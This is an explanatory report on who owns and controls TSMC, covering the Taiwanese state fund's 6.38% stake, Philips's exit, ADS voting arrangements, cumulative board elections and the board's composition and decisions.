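# Who owns and controls TSMC: the Taiwanese state's stake, foreign shareholders and the board

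## How TSMC went from a state-backed venture to a widely held company

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so anyone who could direct what it makes, for whom and where would have great influence over who can build and run large AI systems. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's founding capital in 1987. The government now owns 6.38% of the company, and foreign investors own most of the rest.

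Each TSMC common share gives its holder a vote and a claim on dividends. TSMC had 25.9 billion common shares at the end of 2024, according to its *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual report that a foreign company listed in the United States files with the US securities regulator. Common shares trade in Taipei. Investors in New York buy American depositary shares (ADSs) instead. Citibank, the depositary bank, holds the common shares and issues one ADS for every five. The certificate for an ADS is an American depositary receipt (ADR). The state holds its stake through the National Development Fund (NDF), the investment fund of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. The NDF appears in older documents as the Development Fund.

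### The founding money

TSMC grew out of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed laboratory meant to help build up Taiwanese industry. In 1985 ITRI's president, Morris Chang, who had earlier run Texas Instruments' worldwide chip operations, proposed a company that would only manufacture chips and leave design to its customers. The chip industry was in a slump at the time. According to SemiWiki, an industry news site, Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest, and only Philips, the Dutch electronics group, agreed to.

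According to Caixin Global's *In profile how Morris Chang built TSMC into a chipmaking colossus* (2026), the government took 48.3% of TSMC's $145 million founding capital (about $70 million) and Philips took 27.6% (about $40 million). That left 24.1%, or $35 million, for private investors in Taiwan. TSMC was then incorporated on 21 February 1987.

Accounts vary considerably in the dollar figures they give. SemiWiki reports that Philips paid $58 million. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, describes a first round of $48 million and two more in 1988, for a total of $282 million. A blog at the design-software company Cadence, retelling a talk by TSMC's first chief executive, Jim Dykes, gives an authorised capital of $193 million. Some accounts probably counted money pledged, and others money paid in by a certain date. The accounts differ little on the ownership percentages, which matter more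 for control. They put the state's share at 48% and Philips's at 27.5% to 28%.

The government asked several of Taiwan's wealthy families to invest, according to SemiWiki, and TechInsights writes that the Taiwanese companies "had their arms twisted". The state's 48.3% stake, just short of a majority, therefore understates its influence in 1987. Officials had recruited many of the other shareholders, and Chang, who chaired TSMC from the start, also ran ITRI, a state-backed institute. He stayed at ITRI, first as president and then as chairman, until 1994, according to SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*. In 1997 TSMC was still leasing its first factory's buildings and equipment from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the land from ITRI, according to TSMC's *Important Contracts*.

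The state also obtained a right to use TSMC's capacity under an agreement with ITRI that took effect on 1 January 1987. The government, or a designee that TSMC approves, can use up to 35% of that capacity, provided this does not prejudice existing commitments to customers. The agreement renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. TSMC reported in its *2018 Annual Report* that the government had not invoked the right by the end of that year. The terms do not tie the right to the size of the state's shareholding, so it could survive every later share sale.

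### What Philips gave and what it got

Philips gave TSMC technical help as well as money. The main document is a contract dated 31 December 1986, seven weeks before TSMC's incorporation, which survives in revised form as Philips and TSMC's *Technology Co-operation Agreement* (1997). The two companies undertook to keep their manufacturing processes compatible. Once they had agreed to share a process, a chip that Philips produced in volume was supposed to have the same electrical performance when TSMC made it, at much the same yield and cost. To achieve this, they exchanged manufacturing data, trained each other's engineers and held research reviews twice a year, one in Hsinchu and one in Eindhoven. Philips also stationed an expert at TSMC.

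Philips also promised to use its best efforts to extend its patent licence deals with other chip companies to TSMC. TSMC was a young manufacturer with few patents of its own to trade, and would otherwise have had to bargain with each of those companies or risk a lawsuit.

In return, TSMC paid Philips a percentage of the net selling price of everything it sold, so Philips earned money on TSMC's sales as well as on its TSMC shares. The published contract omits the rates, except for a minimum of 1% in the final years of the term.

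Philips also had considerable influence on the board. TSMC announced that the new directors elected at its 1997 shareholders' meeting included three representatives of Philips and two of the NDF. An institution that wins a board seat can replace the person representing it, as Philips did in September 2003 when Scott McGregor took over from Jaap van Oost. Chang also writes in his autobiography that Philips had an option to buy out TSMC. Fully exercising it would have made Taiwan's national chip project a subsidiary of a Dutch company.

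The patent cover gave Philips further leverage over TSMC, especially when Philips wanted to sell its stake. TSMC warned investors in its *Form 20-F* for 2003 (2004) that it could lose certain licence rights if Philips' stake fell below certain percentages. TSMC might then have had to buy licences elsewhere or redesign some of its processes. This may be partly why the two companies later planned Philips' exit together.

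### Two listings, and who was selling

According to TSMC's *Form F-3 Registration Statement* (2003), its common shares began trading on the Taiwan Stock Exchange on 5 September 1994 and its ADSs on the New York Stock Exchange on 8 October 1997. The listings gave the founders a market in which to sell their shares, though listing did not itself change any shareholder's percentage.

They used it at once in New York. The first offering there consisted of 24 million ADSs at $24.78 each, worth about $595 million. All of the underlying shares came from existing shareholders, according to the table of ADS issues in TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. The table does not name the seller, but it was probably Philips. TSMC's *Form 20-F* for 2003 says Philips had sold 124 million ADSs in two transactions since October 1997. One was a sale of 100 million in November 2003, so the other was 24 million, the same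 number as in the New York offering.

By June 2000, seven more offerings had brought in about $2.4 billion. The last was the largest, at 32.7 million ADSs for $1.17 billion. Existing shareholders supplied most of the shares in these offerings as well, though TSMC issued new ones at least once. The source of the shares matters for control because a sale by an existing shareholder transfers votes without changing anyone else's percentage, while issuing new shares for cash reduces the percentage held by every shareholder who doesn't buy.

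The stock dividends that TSMC paid every year from 1998 to 2009 did not change any shareholder's percentage, because each received free shares in proportion to its holding. They do, however, make comparisons of share counts across years misleading. The NDF owned 1.50 billion shares in March 2004 and 1.65 billion according to TSMC's *2017 Annual Report*, but its percentage had fallen.

### The state sells down

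The NDF made most of its New York sales within about two years. It sold 14 million ADSs in June 2001, 20 million that November, 30.2 million in February 2002 and 86.5 million in July 2003. The last sale represented roughly 2% of the company and reduced the fund's stake to 7.42%.

These sales explain only a small part of the fall in the NDF's stake from 48.3%. Between 1997 and early 2004, the fund sold 187.5 million ADSs, equivalent to 938 million common shares. Based on the number of shares outstanding at the time, these sales reduced its stake by well under ten percentage points in total. The remaining thirty-odd points must have other causes, such as sales inside Taiwan and new shares that the fund did not take up.

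In February 2004 the fund announced plans to sell up to 640 million more shares that year. FinanceAsia reported that in 2005 the fund and Philips, TSMC's two founders, jointly sold 151.7 million ADSs at $8.60 each, a 3.1% stake for $1.3 billion. It also reported that roughly 150 accounts took part and that about half of the demand came from the United States. The sale moved shares from two owners with board representation to many investors without it. TSMC's *2017 Annual Report* lists the NDF as holding 1,653,709,980 of 25,930,380,458 shares, the 6.38% it still holds.

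| Date | NDF | Philips | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 1987 | 48.3% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| October 2003 | 7.4% | 21.5% | 71.1% |
| March 2004 | 7.42% | 19.09% | 73.49% |
| *2017 Annual Report* | 6.38% | 0% | 93.62% |

The founding shareholders' influence on the board also shrank, partly because they sold shares and partly because the board grew. According to TSMC, shareholders enlarged the board from seven seats to nine in 2002 and gave the new seats to two outsiders: Lester Thurow, a professor at MIT, and Peter Bonfield, a former chief executive of British Telecommunications. By early 2004, Philips had two of the nine directors and the NDF had one. Each also had a supervisor, an officer whom shareholders elected separately from the directors.

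Even so, TSMC told American investors that year that Philips and the NDF "could each be deemed" a controlling shareholder under US securities law, although the NDF held only 7.42% and had no special votes. This was a legal precaution about how a regulator might see the matter, and it doesn't establish that the NDF could control the company. But it shows that TSMC's lawyers did not think a small stake was enough to rule out control. By then, the next-largest holders on record were two arms of the American fund manager Capital Group, with 6.50% and 5.40%.

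### Philips leaves

Philips's stake in TSMC fell over time, but it rose from 22.47% to 30.23% of the company's equity in November 2000, when Philips bought 1.3 billion preferred shares from TSMC. The shares paid a fixed dividend of 3.5% a year, and TSMC redeemed them all in May 2003.

Philips began reducing its stake that autumn. On 8 October 2003 TSMC's board agreed to sponsor the conversion of up to 500 million of Philips' common shares into American depositary shares (ADSs). Philips wanted the proceeds to reduce its net debt, according to TSMC's announcement (2003). The sale went through in November and cut Philips' stake to about 19%. Philips kept its board seats. It also kept its business ties with TSMC, which included a joint factory in Singapore and a development project at Crolles in France, according to the fuller text at Design & Reuse. Large shareholders needed the board's cooperation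 to reach buyers in New York, which gave TSMC some say over how its founding shareholders left.

In 2006 Philips sold a majority of its semiconductor division, now NXP, and TSMC's *Material Contracts* records that the rights in the Singapore factory went with it. Philips, a maker of lighting and medical equipment, then had little reason to keep its stake in TSMC. On 9 March 2007 the two companies published a four-step plan to sell the whole stake, then 16.2% and worth about $8.5 billion. Philips' finance chief, Pierre-Jean Sivignon, called the sale "a logical consequence" of the decision to leave semiconductors.

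The sales ran as follows:

- **March 2007.** Philips sold 887 million shares at NT$65 each, for $1.75 billion, and went from 16.2% to 12.8%, as the Taipei Times (2007) reported. The buyers were long-term financial investors in Taiwan, according to Microwave Journal's *Philips sells shares in TSMC*.
- **May 2007.** A public offering in New York came next, which TSMC (2007) had planned at 240 million ADSs, or 1.2 billion common shares. The price was $10.68 per ADS, and Philips kept about 2.1 billion shares, Evertiq (2007) reported.
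- **November and December 2007.** TSMC itself was the buyer. It took back 800 million shares from Philips for about $1.5 billion, by the account in domain-b's *Philips completes sale of TSMC shares* (2008). Philips was left with 5.0%, and Philips (2007) still expected to need until 2010 to dispose of it.
- **May to August 2008.** TSMC announced another buyback on 13 May to help the exit along, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Material Information* (2008). On 14 August Philips (2008) announced the sale of its last 383 million shares for about €455 million, more than two years ahead of schedule.

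Philips's remaining representative on TSMC's board resigned on the day the companies published the plan, when Philips still owned 16.2% of TSMC. Philips also committed to holding no board seat from then on, and it remained a large shareholder without board representation for the next seventeen months.

The choice of buyers mattered as much, because a single purchaser of the whole 16.2% would have become TSMC's largest shareholder, far ahead of the Taiwanese state, and could have asked for the board seats that Philips had held. The plan made this unlikely by splitting the stake between Taiwanese institutions, the public market in New York and TSMC's own buybacks, and by limiting any other sale to financial investors whom both companies accepted. TSMC (2008) confirmed that it had agreed to the buyers of the final block. No single investor took over Philips's position, and TSMC's management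 in effect had a veto over who could.

The buybacks also slightly favoured the state. TSMC planned to cancel the shares it repurchased, which raises the percentage held by everyone who does not sell. Cancelling 800 million of about 26 billion shares would lift a 6.2% holding to almost 6.4%. The NDF is now TSMC's largest single shareholder because it stopped selling at 6.38%, while Philips sold its entire stake.

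## Who holds the shares today and how shares become votes

Although the NDF is the largest single shareholder, it is only the second-largest entry on TSMC's share register. TSMC listed its ten largest registered holders as of 17 December 2025 in its 2025 annual report:

| Registered holder | Stake | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ADS depositary | 20.49% | Common shares behind the ADSs |
| NDF | 6.38% | Taiwanese state fund |
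| Government of Singapore | 2.08% | Foreign state investor |
| Norges Bank | 1.81% | Norway's central bank, which manages the country's oil fund |
| Yuanta/P-shares Taiwan Top 50 ETF | 1.61% | Taiwanese index fund |
| Vanguard Total International Stock Index Fund | 1.37% | US index fund |
| Vanguard Emerging Markets Stock Index Fund | 1.27% | US index fund |
| New Labor Pension Fund | 1.20% | Retirement savings of Taiwanese workers |
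| iShares Core MSCI Emerging Markets ETF | 0.97% | US index fund |
| EUPAC Fund | 0.71% | US fund whose managers pick stocks |

These ten hold 37.9% of the company between them. Everyone else on the register has 0.71% or less.

### Why the depositary is not an owner

Someone who buys an ADS in New York usually holds it through a broker. Most brokers hold their clients' ADSs through Cede & Co., a company that keeps securities in its own name for much of the American market. The common shares behind the ADSs are in the name of a Citibank nominee, the only name in this chain that appears on TSMC's register in Taipei. Citibank passes the dividends on to the ADS holders after tax, so the 20.49% is the combined stake of many investors.

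TSMC knows little about who owns its American depositary shares (ADSs). In February 2025 Citibank told the company that Cede & Co. and 173 other registered holders held all 1.06 billion ADSs, according to the *Form 20-F* filed that April. TSMC added that it had no further information about how many of its shares Americans own.

The top-ten list therefore understates the stake of any institution that owns ADSs as well as common shares. It also lists a fund manager's funds separately. Vanguard's two funds together hold 2.64%, more than Singapore.

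Total foreign ownership, which is also sometimes confused with the ADS figure, is much larger because many foreigners buy common shares directly in Taipei. Six of the ten holders on the list are such investors, and together they own 8.2% of TSMC. Adding the ADSs brings the foreign total to at least 28.7%, ignoring the few ADSs that Taiwanese investors may own. Foreign investors own more than half of TSMC, so at least another 21% must be in foreign accounts too small to make the list.

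### What the Taiwanese state holds

Two of the ten holders, the NDF with 6.38% and the New Labor Pension Fund with 1.20%, have ties to the Taiwanese state. Together they hold about 7.6%. The NDF is a long-term holder, and its representative was one of the ten directors whose election TSMC (2024) announced in June 2024. The pension fund, which invests to pay for workers' retirement, is more passive and has no board seat, but its shares carry the same voting rights as the NDF's.

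Taiwan also has a National Financial Stabilization Fund, which buys shares to support the stock market when prices fall sharply. It is not on the list, so it held at most 0.71% of TSMC in its own name in December 2025. Even at that maximum, the three funds together would have held about 8.3%. Other public pension and insurance funds may also own small stakes.

The NDF also owns 16.25% of Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller foundry unrelated to the Vanguard funds. TSMC owns 27.55% of the same foundry. This shared ownership makes the state and TSMC business partners but gives the state no extra votes at TSMC.

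Four of the ten holders are index funds, which together own 5.2% of TSMC. They hold the stock because it belongs to the index they track, so they can't easily sell if they dislike what management does, but they can still vote.

### One share, one vote

TSMC's articles of incorporation, its basic rules, give each share one vote. The articles, included in the *2024 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting Agenda* (2024), give the government no veto or other special right. TSMC has no "golden share", a share with special powers, such as a veto over a takeover, that some governments keep when they privatise a company. Common stock was TSMC's only type of share in February 2026, and major shareholders have the same voting rights as other shareholders, according to the *Form 20-F*.

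Larger shareholders have some additional rights, but these depend only on the size of the stake, and several shareholders can combine their shares to reach a threshold.

| Stake | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| 1% | Put one proposal of up to 300 Chinese characters to the annual meeting, and nominate candidates for the board |
| 1%, held for six months | Require the audit committee to sue a director for unlawful conduct |
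| 3%, held for over a year | Require the board to call a special shareholders' meeting |
| Over 50%, held for three months | Call a special meeting without the board |

The NDF alone holds more than the 3% needed to call a meeting. Singapore and Norges Bank together hold 3.9%, so they could call one jointly, but winning a vote at the meeting would be much harder.

An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes present at a meeting where more than half of all shares are represented. Taiwanese law sets stricter requirements for some decisions, including changing the articles, removing a director, merging the company, and selling an important part of the business. These need a majority of the votes present at a meeting where two-thirds of all shares are represented. Listed companies such as TSMC can instead approve them with two-thirds of the votes present if more than half of all shares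 are represented.

The effect of these rules depends on turnout. If holders of 80% of the shares take part, an ordinary resolution needs the support of just over 40% of all shares, and a change to the articles needs 53.3%. Shareholders with more than 26.7% could block the change. The NDF would cast 8.0% of the votes at such a meeting (6.38 divided by 80), or 9.5% together with the pension fund. It would need several times as many votes to block a change to the articles.

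In June 2024 the board asked shareholders to amend the articles of incorporation to set a minimum proportion of independent directors and limit how long they may serve. It put another revision of the articles on the agenda for June 2026 (TSMC, 2026).

### How the ADSs vote

ADS holders vote through Citibank, under a contract called the deposit agreement. The *Form 20-F* sets out two procedures, one for electing directors and one for everything else.

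Except in elections, all the shares behind the ADSs vote the same way. If the holders of at least 51% of the ADSs send in the same instruction, it applies to every ADS, including those whose owners disagreed or did not reply. If no instruction reaches 51%, a "voting representative", who is TSMC's chairman or someone the chairman chooses, may vote the whole block as he or she sees fit. So if the holders of 50% of the ADSs voted against a proposal and the rest did not reply, the chairman could still cast every ADS vote in favour.

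The one safeguard mainly protects Citibank. Before handing over this discretion, the bank must have a Taiwanese lawyer's opinion that the agreement is valid and that the bank will not be liable for the result.

At 80% turnout, the ADS block would be 25.6% of the votes cast, more than three times the NDF's share. TSMC's directors and executive officers, excluding the NDF, owned only 0.27% of the company in February 2025, so the deposit agreement can give the chairman far more votes than all of them have through their own shares. If the ADS block and the NDF voted together, they would have 33.6% of the votes cast at that turnout, just enough to block a change to the articles.

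How much discretion the chairman has in practice depends on how many ADS holders send instructions and how far they agree. Large institutions usually vote, and they often vote alike on routine matters, so the 51% instruction may well be common. But if the holders are divided, the chairman votes the whole block, and these votes matter most on contested proposals.

In director elections, Citibank passes on each holder's instructions separately, and the representative has discretion only over ADSs whose owners sent no instructions. An institution such as the NDF may replace its candidate before the meeting, and votes that ADS holders have already cast for the original candidate then count for the replacement.

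ADS holders need 51% of all ADSs, equal to about 10.4% of the company, to put forward a proposal of their own, while direct shareholders need 1%. ADS holders may submit only one proposal a year, and those who sign it must agree to pay the costs. For the 2026 annual meeting, they could submit it from 31 March to 7 April, according to TSMC's *Submission Period for 2026 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting* (2026).

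An ADS holder who wants an ordinary shareholder's rights can exchange the ADSs for common shares. Foreigners who do this must register with the Taiwan Stock Exchange and appoint a local agent, a custodian and a tax guarantor. This is probably little trouble for a sovereign wealth fund but a lot of trouble for a private investor.

Taiwan's financial regulator limits how many shares can back ADSs, so the block can't grow freely. Investors can generally turn existing shares into new ADSs only to replace ones that others have cancelled.

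### Could the NDF win a board seat alone?

TSMC elects its directors by cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders. When there are ten seats to fill, each share carries ten votes, and its owner can give all ten to one candidate.

The result depends heavily on how TSMC counts the votes. Three of the ten seats are for ordinary directors and seven are for independent directors, who may not represent a government or corporate shareholder, so the NDF's candidate can win only an ordinary seat. Under TSMC's election rules, shareholders vote for both groups at the same time, but the candidates with the most votes in each group win that group's seats.

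If 100 shares are present at a meeting, they carry 1,000 votes in total. At 80% turnout, the NDF would hold eight of those shares and could give all 80 of its votes to its own candidate. The other shareholders would have 920 votes. To defeat the NDF's candidate, they would have to give three other ordinary candidates at least 81 votes each, or 243 in total, which would leave up to 677 votes for the independent seats.

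The NDF can be sure of a seat only if the other shareholders can't put three candidates ahead of its own. If the NDF has a share *x* of the votes and the others split theirs equally among three candidates, each of the three gets (1 − *x*)/3. The NDF's share is larger than that when it has more than a quarter of the votes.

If all ten seats were in a single pool, the NDF's opponents would need ten candidates, instead of three, ahead of the NDF's to keep it off the board. Any share of the votes over one-eleventh, or 9.1%, would then be enough for the NDF to win a seat. At 80% turnout, it would fall short of that threshold too.

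The *Form 20-F* describes the procedure slightly differently, with shareholders casting separate ballots for the two groups, but the threshold for an ordinary seat would still be a quarter.

The 80% turnout is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A valid election needs more than half of all shares to be represented, and even at that minimum the NDF would have less than 12.8% of the votes. Its share of the votes would pass one-eleventh if turnout fell below about 70%, but it could never reach a quarter by itself.

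In a contested election, the NDF might need support from others. At 80% turnout, a guaranteed seat takes just over 20% of all shares, or about 13.6 percentage points more than the NDF owns. The New Labor Pension Fund could supply only 1.2 of those points. The chairman's representative could supply the rest if about 60% of ADS holders sent no instructions. If no ADS holders sent instructions, the representative would have enough votes to elect one ordinary director without the NDF.

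If only three people stand for the three ordinary seats, all three win regardless of how shareholders vote. The NDF can nominate its own candidate because it owns more than 1% of the shares, but any other holder or group with 1% could nominate a rival.

Shareholders can also remove a director with a two-thirds vote. If a shareholder with 30% of the votes elected a director, the other 70% could vote that director out. Only a shareholder with more than a third of the votes could prevent this.

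### Who may buy more

Taiwan places few limits on ordinary foreign investors. According to the *Form 20-F*, they must register with the Taiwan Stock Exchange, and their custodians report their trading and holdings every month. Taiwan limits foreign ownership in some industries, such as telecommunications, but has no general cap on how much of a listed company foreigners may own, individually or together. Foreigners who want to invest directly without registering with the exchange need approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs' Department of Investment Review.

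A buyer could also ask TSMC to issue new shares, but the current articles leave little room for this. They allow 28.05 billion shares, and TSMC had issued 25.93 billion by February 2026. Another 500 million are reserved for employee stock options. An investor that received all the remaining shares would own about 5.9% of the enlarged company, slightly less than the NDF. A larger issue would need a two-thirds vote to change the articles.

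Existing shareholders normally have the right to buy most of any new shares issued for cash, unless a shareholders' meeting waives that right or approves a private placement. These rules would also apply to a foreign government, including the United States if it pursued proposals for a stake.

The rules for investors from mainland China are much stricter. Institutions that Beijing has licensed to invest abroad may buy Taiwanese shares, but each must hold less than 10% of any listed company and may bring in no more than $100 million. Together they may invest no more than $500 million in the Taiwanese market, about a tenth of the NT$155.6 billion that TSMC set aside for a single quarterly dividend in February 2026.

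Other mainland investors may buy shares in a listed Taiwanese company only if the Department of Investment Review approves a stake of 10% or more. A mainland investor also needs approval to become a director. Buying ADSs in New York does not get around these rules, because mainland citizens and companies generally can't exchange ADSs for common shares. They could send Citibank voting instructions, but except in the election of directors, their votes would be cast the same way as the rest of the block.

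## Who sits on the board and what it decides

TSMC's shareholders last elected a full board on 4 June 2024, for terms that end on 3 June 2027. Only ten candidates stood for the ten seats, so the number of votes needed to win one did not affect the result. Nine of the people elected still serve. The NDF holds the tenth seat and has since replaced its representative.

| Director | Role | Nationality | Joined | Main background |
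|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.C. Wei | Chairman and chief executive | Taiwan | 2017 | TSMC executive since 1998 |
| F.C. Tseng | Director | Taiwan | 1997 | Former president and vice chairman of TSMC |
| Chun-Hsien Yeh | Director, for the NDF | Taiwan | 2025 | Economist and cabinet minister |
| Peter Bonfield | Independent director | UK | 2002 | Former chief executive of British Telecommunications |
| Michael Splinter | Independent director | US | 2015 | Former chief executive of Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment |
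| Moshe Gavrielov | Independent director | US | 2019 | Former chief executive of Xilinx, a chip designer |
| Rafael Reif | Independent director | US | 2021 | Former president of MIT |
| Ursula Burns | Independent director | US | 2024 | Former chief executive of Xerox |
| Lynn Elsenhans | Independent director | US | 2024 | Former chief executive of Sunoco, an oil company |
| Chuan Lin | Independent director | Taiwan | 2024 | Former premier and finance minister |

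Half the directors are American, but the US government has no seat. The seven independent directors can outvote the other three, so neither Wei nor the NDF can win a vote without support from several of them.

### One person as chairman and chief executive

Mark Liu, the previous chairman, retired after the 2024 shareholders' meeting. The new board met the same day and unanimously elected Wei, who was already chief executive, to both posts. TSMC gave no reason in its announcement for combining the posts. Companies that do this usually argue that a single leader can act faster and is clearly responsible for the results.

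Wei is both chairman and chief executive. The usual objection to combining the roles is that a board finds it harder to judge the chief executive, and dismiss him if necessary, when he also runs the board. The objection is stronger at TSMC because the chairman can control the votes of American depositary shares whose holders give no instructions in a director election, so Wei can help elect the people who supervise him. He also sits on the committee that selects candidates for the independent seats.

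There are some checks on this. The committee that reviews executive pay is made up entirely of independent directors, and Wei leaves the room when it discusses his own pay. Independent directors also have enough votes on the board to block any proposal he makes.

### The NDF's seat

The NDF itself is the director, and it appoints a person to attend and vote on its behalf. Shareholders elected the NDF on 4 June 2024 with Ming-Hsin Kung as its representative. The fund replaced Kung with Chin-Ching Liu two days later, and Liu with Yeh on 1 September 2025. Neither change required a shareholder vote. All three have headed the National Development Council, the cabinet's economic planning agency, so the fund seems to appoint whoever holds that post.

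Yeh heads the council, is a minister without portfolio, and convenes the committee that manages the NDF, according to his biography on TSMC's website. He spent most of his career as an academic economist and has worked on game theory and the fair division of resources. The biography lists no job in the chip industry.

Yeh is a serving minister, so his seat lets the Taiwanese government take part in the board's discussions of TSMC's strategy and investments. He can ask questions, argue and vote, and he hears about plans before the public does. But he has only one of the board's ten votes and sits on none of its three committees.

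### What "independent" means

Taiwan's financial regulator sets the test for independent directors, which TSMC summarises in its 2025 annual report. Besides not representing a government or company, an independent director can't hold the same post at more than three other Taiwanese public companies. The other main conditions apply during the director's term and for the two years before the election. In that time the person must not have been:

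- an employee of TSMC or one of its affiliates;
- an individual owner of 1% or more of the shares, or one of the ten largest shareholders;
- a director, supervisor or employee of an institution that owns at least 5% of TSMC, is among its five largest shareholders or has a representative on its board;
- a director, supervisor, officer or 5% owner of certain companies that do business with TSMC;
- a paid provider of audit services to TSMC, or of other professional services worth more than NT$500,000 (roughly $16,000) over two years.

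Close relatives of many of these people are also ineligible. The third condition bars NDF officials from the independent seats because the fund has a representative on the board. It doesn't cover the rest of the Taiwanese government, so a former minister or a current adviser to the president can qualify.

Chuan Lin is an independent director with close ties to the government. He has been budget minister, finance minister and premier, and as premier he led the cabinet that owns the NDF. He is now a senior advisor to Taiwan's president. He also once chaired Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a smaller foundry that TSMC and the NDF both part-own. Lin meets the legal test for independence, and nothing on record suggests that he takes instructions from the president's office. But he gives the government a second, informal channel to the board, although it can't replace him.

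Several of TSMC's American directors have had ties to the US government. Splinter chaired an industry committee that advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce. TSMC also lists him as chair of the trustees of Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a US government chip research centre. Burns chaired the President's Export Council and was vice chair of a Commerce Department council on supply chains from 2022 to 2024. The department also administers US export controls on chips. These were advisory posts and gave the US government no vote at TSMC, but they mean that some directors know American officials well and probably understand what those officials want from the company.

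Elsenhans is a director of Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company. Reif belongs to both the Chinese and American academies of engineering. The independent directors have links to so many governments that they seem unlikely to act as a bloc for any one of them.

The test also allows some business ties. Reif co-chairs a technical advisory board at Applied Materials, which sells equipment to chipmakers, but that role does not make him a director or officer. Gavrielov sits on the board of the Dutch chip company NXP, a former Philips division that has a joint venture with VIS. He also chairs SiMa Technologies (SiMa.ai), an AI chip start-up that TSMC's venture fund has invested in, according to IO+'s *TSMC sets up $500 million fund to back the chip ecosystem* (2026). The practical safeguard is for such directors to recuse themselves from particular votes, as Gavrielov did in 2025.

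### How a candidate reaches the board

The Nominating, Corporate Governance and Sustainability Committee recommends candidates for independent seats to the board. The board then puts forward a slate, and shareholders vote on it.

The board approved its slate of ten candidates on 6 February 2024. Shareholders could nominate others from 2 to 11 April, but none did. The NDF got its seat because the board had put Kung on the slate and nobody ran against him. This arrangement suits both sides, but it makes the state's seat depend partly on the board's goodwill.

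The board has three committees:

| Committee | Who may sit on it | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and Risk | All the independent directors, by law | Bonfield (chair) and the other six | Accounts, internal controls, large asset deals, share issues, deals with related companies |
| Compensation and People Development | At least three independent directors | Splinter (chair), Bonfield, Gavrielov, Burns | Pay of directors and executives, succession |
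| Nominating, Corporate Governance and Sustainability | The chairman and three to six independent directors | Lin (chair), Wei, Reif, Elsenhans | Candidates for independent seats, governance rules |

The audit committee is the most powerful of the three committees. If it rejects a proposal, two-thirds of all the directors can still approve it, which means seven votes on a board of ten. The three ordinary directors would need four independent directors to join them, but those four would be a majority of the committee and could have approved the proposal there. An override is therefore unlikely ever to matter, and the independent directors in effect have a veto over the accounts, new shares and large deals.

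Lin chairs the nominating committee but has only one of its four votes, and the full board decides on the slate. His position attracts attention because he is also a presidential advisor, but Wei arguably has more influence over who becomes a director, since he sits on the committee, chairs the board and may control uninstructed ADS votes in the election.

### What the board votes on

The board meets for two days every quarter. Its largest regular decision is how much management may commit to new factories and equipment. The table gives the amounts the board approved, in billions of US dollars.

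| Meeting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17.1 | 45.0 |
| May | 15.2 | 31.3 |
| August | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| November | 15.0 | 40.9 |
| Total | 68.0 | 146.6 |

The total more than doubled in a year. EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) reports that about 48% of the November 2026 package, or $19.4 billion, was for equipment to make advanced chips. The approvals allow TSMC to spend the money, but it may do so over a longer period.

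The board also decides how much capital subsidiaries receive. In May 2026 it approved up to $20 billion more for TSMC Arizona, the company's American manufacturing arm, according to TSMC (2026). In February it had agreed to put up to $30 billion into TSMC Global, a wholly owned subsidiary, to cut the cost of protecting the company against currency swings. Some overseas plants need government approval as well as the board's.

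The board sets the dividend each quarter. It raised the payment from NT$4.50 a share for the last quarter of 2024 to NT$6 for the last quarter of 2025, and then to NT$7 for the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). It also approves bond issues, staff bonuses and senior managers' promotions. At a February 2026 meeting, it promoted seven people to vice president or senior vice president.

Management makes most other decisions. The board's resolutions approve sums for broad purposes, such as "installation of advanced technology capacity", and the published versions don't name customers. They don't set prices or allocate wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes its chips, between Nvidia and its competitors. Managers report to the board on strategy each quarter, and directors can push them to change it. But even with a seat on the board, a shareholder who wanted TSMC to favour or refuse a particular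 customer would have little to vote on. The directors have a more direct say over how much TSMC builds and where.

### The record for 2025

The directors holding the ten board seats attended all four regular meetings in 2025. No independent director recorded an objection or reservation about any resolution, and TSMC reports no recorded dissent by any director on an important resolution. The audit committee approved everything unanimously, and the board adopted every recommendation of its committees. In their self-assessment, the directors gave the board 4.72 out of 5.

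In 2025 the NDF's representatives didn't go on record against management on any important matter, but that doesn't rule out quieter disagreement. Managers can sound out directors before a meeting and change or withdraw a proposal that directors would oppose, and TSMC doesn't publish what directors say over the two days. The record therefore doesn't show whether the board did its job well or simply approved whatever it received.

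The recusals, where directors stay out of a discussion and vote because of a conflict of interest, say a bit more. Wei recused himself from the decision on his own pay, and Tseng from a donation to a TSMC foundation that he chairs. The other two cases involved sales of used TSMC equipment:

- **To VSMC, for $71 million to $73 million.** VSMC is the joint venture of VIS and NXP, in which VIS is the parent company. Tseng, who is vice chairman of VIS, and Gavrielov, who is a director of NXP, both recused themselves. The board approved the sale in May.
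- **To VIS itself, for $20 million to $23 million.** Tseng recused himself again, and so did Yeh, because the NDF is a director of both VIS and TSMC. The board approved the sale in November.

In the second case the state was on both sides of the deal. It owns a larger percentage of VIS, the buyer, than of TSMC, the seller, so it would have gained more from a low price than it lost. Yeh's recusal was therefore sensible. Liu, who represented the NDF in May, isn't on the list of directors who recused themselves from the VSMC sale, although VIS owns most of VSMC. TSMC may have treated the NDF's stake as a conflict only when the NDF was itself a director of the other company. That would be odd, since Tseng's post at VIS was enough for him to recuse himself both times.

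### Buying into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 10 November 2026 the board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of AI models. *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the board also approved $500 million for a new investment company. According to IO+, TSMC disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it will buy common shares in Anthropic, at Anthropic's initial public offering price, and preferred shares in OpenAI.

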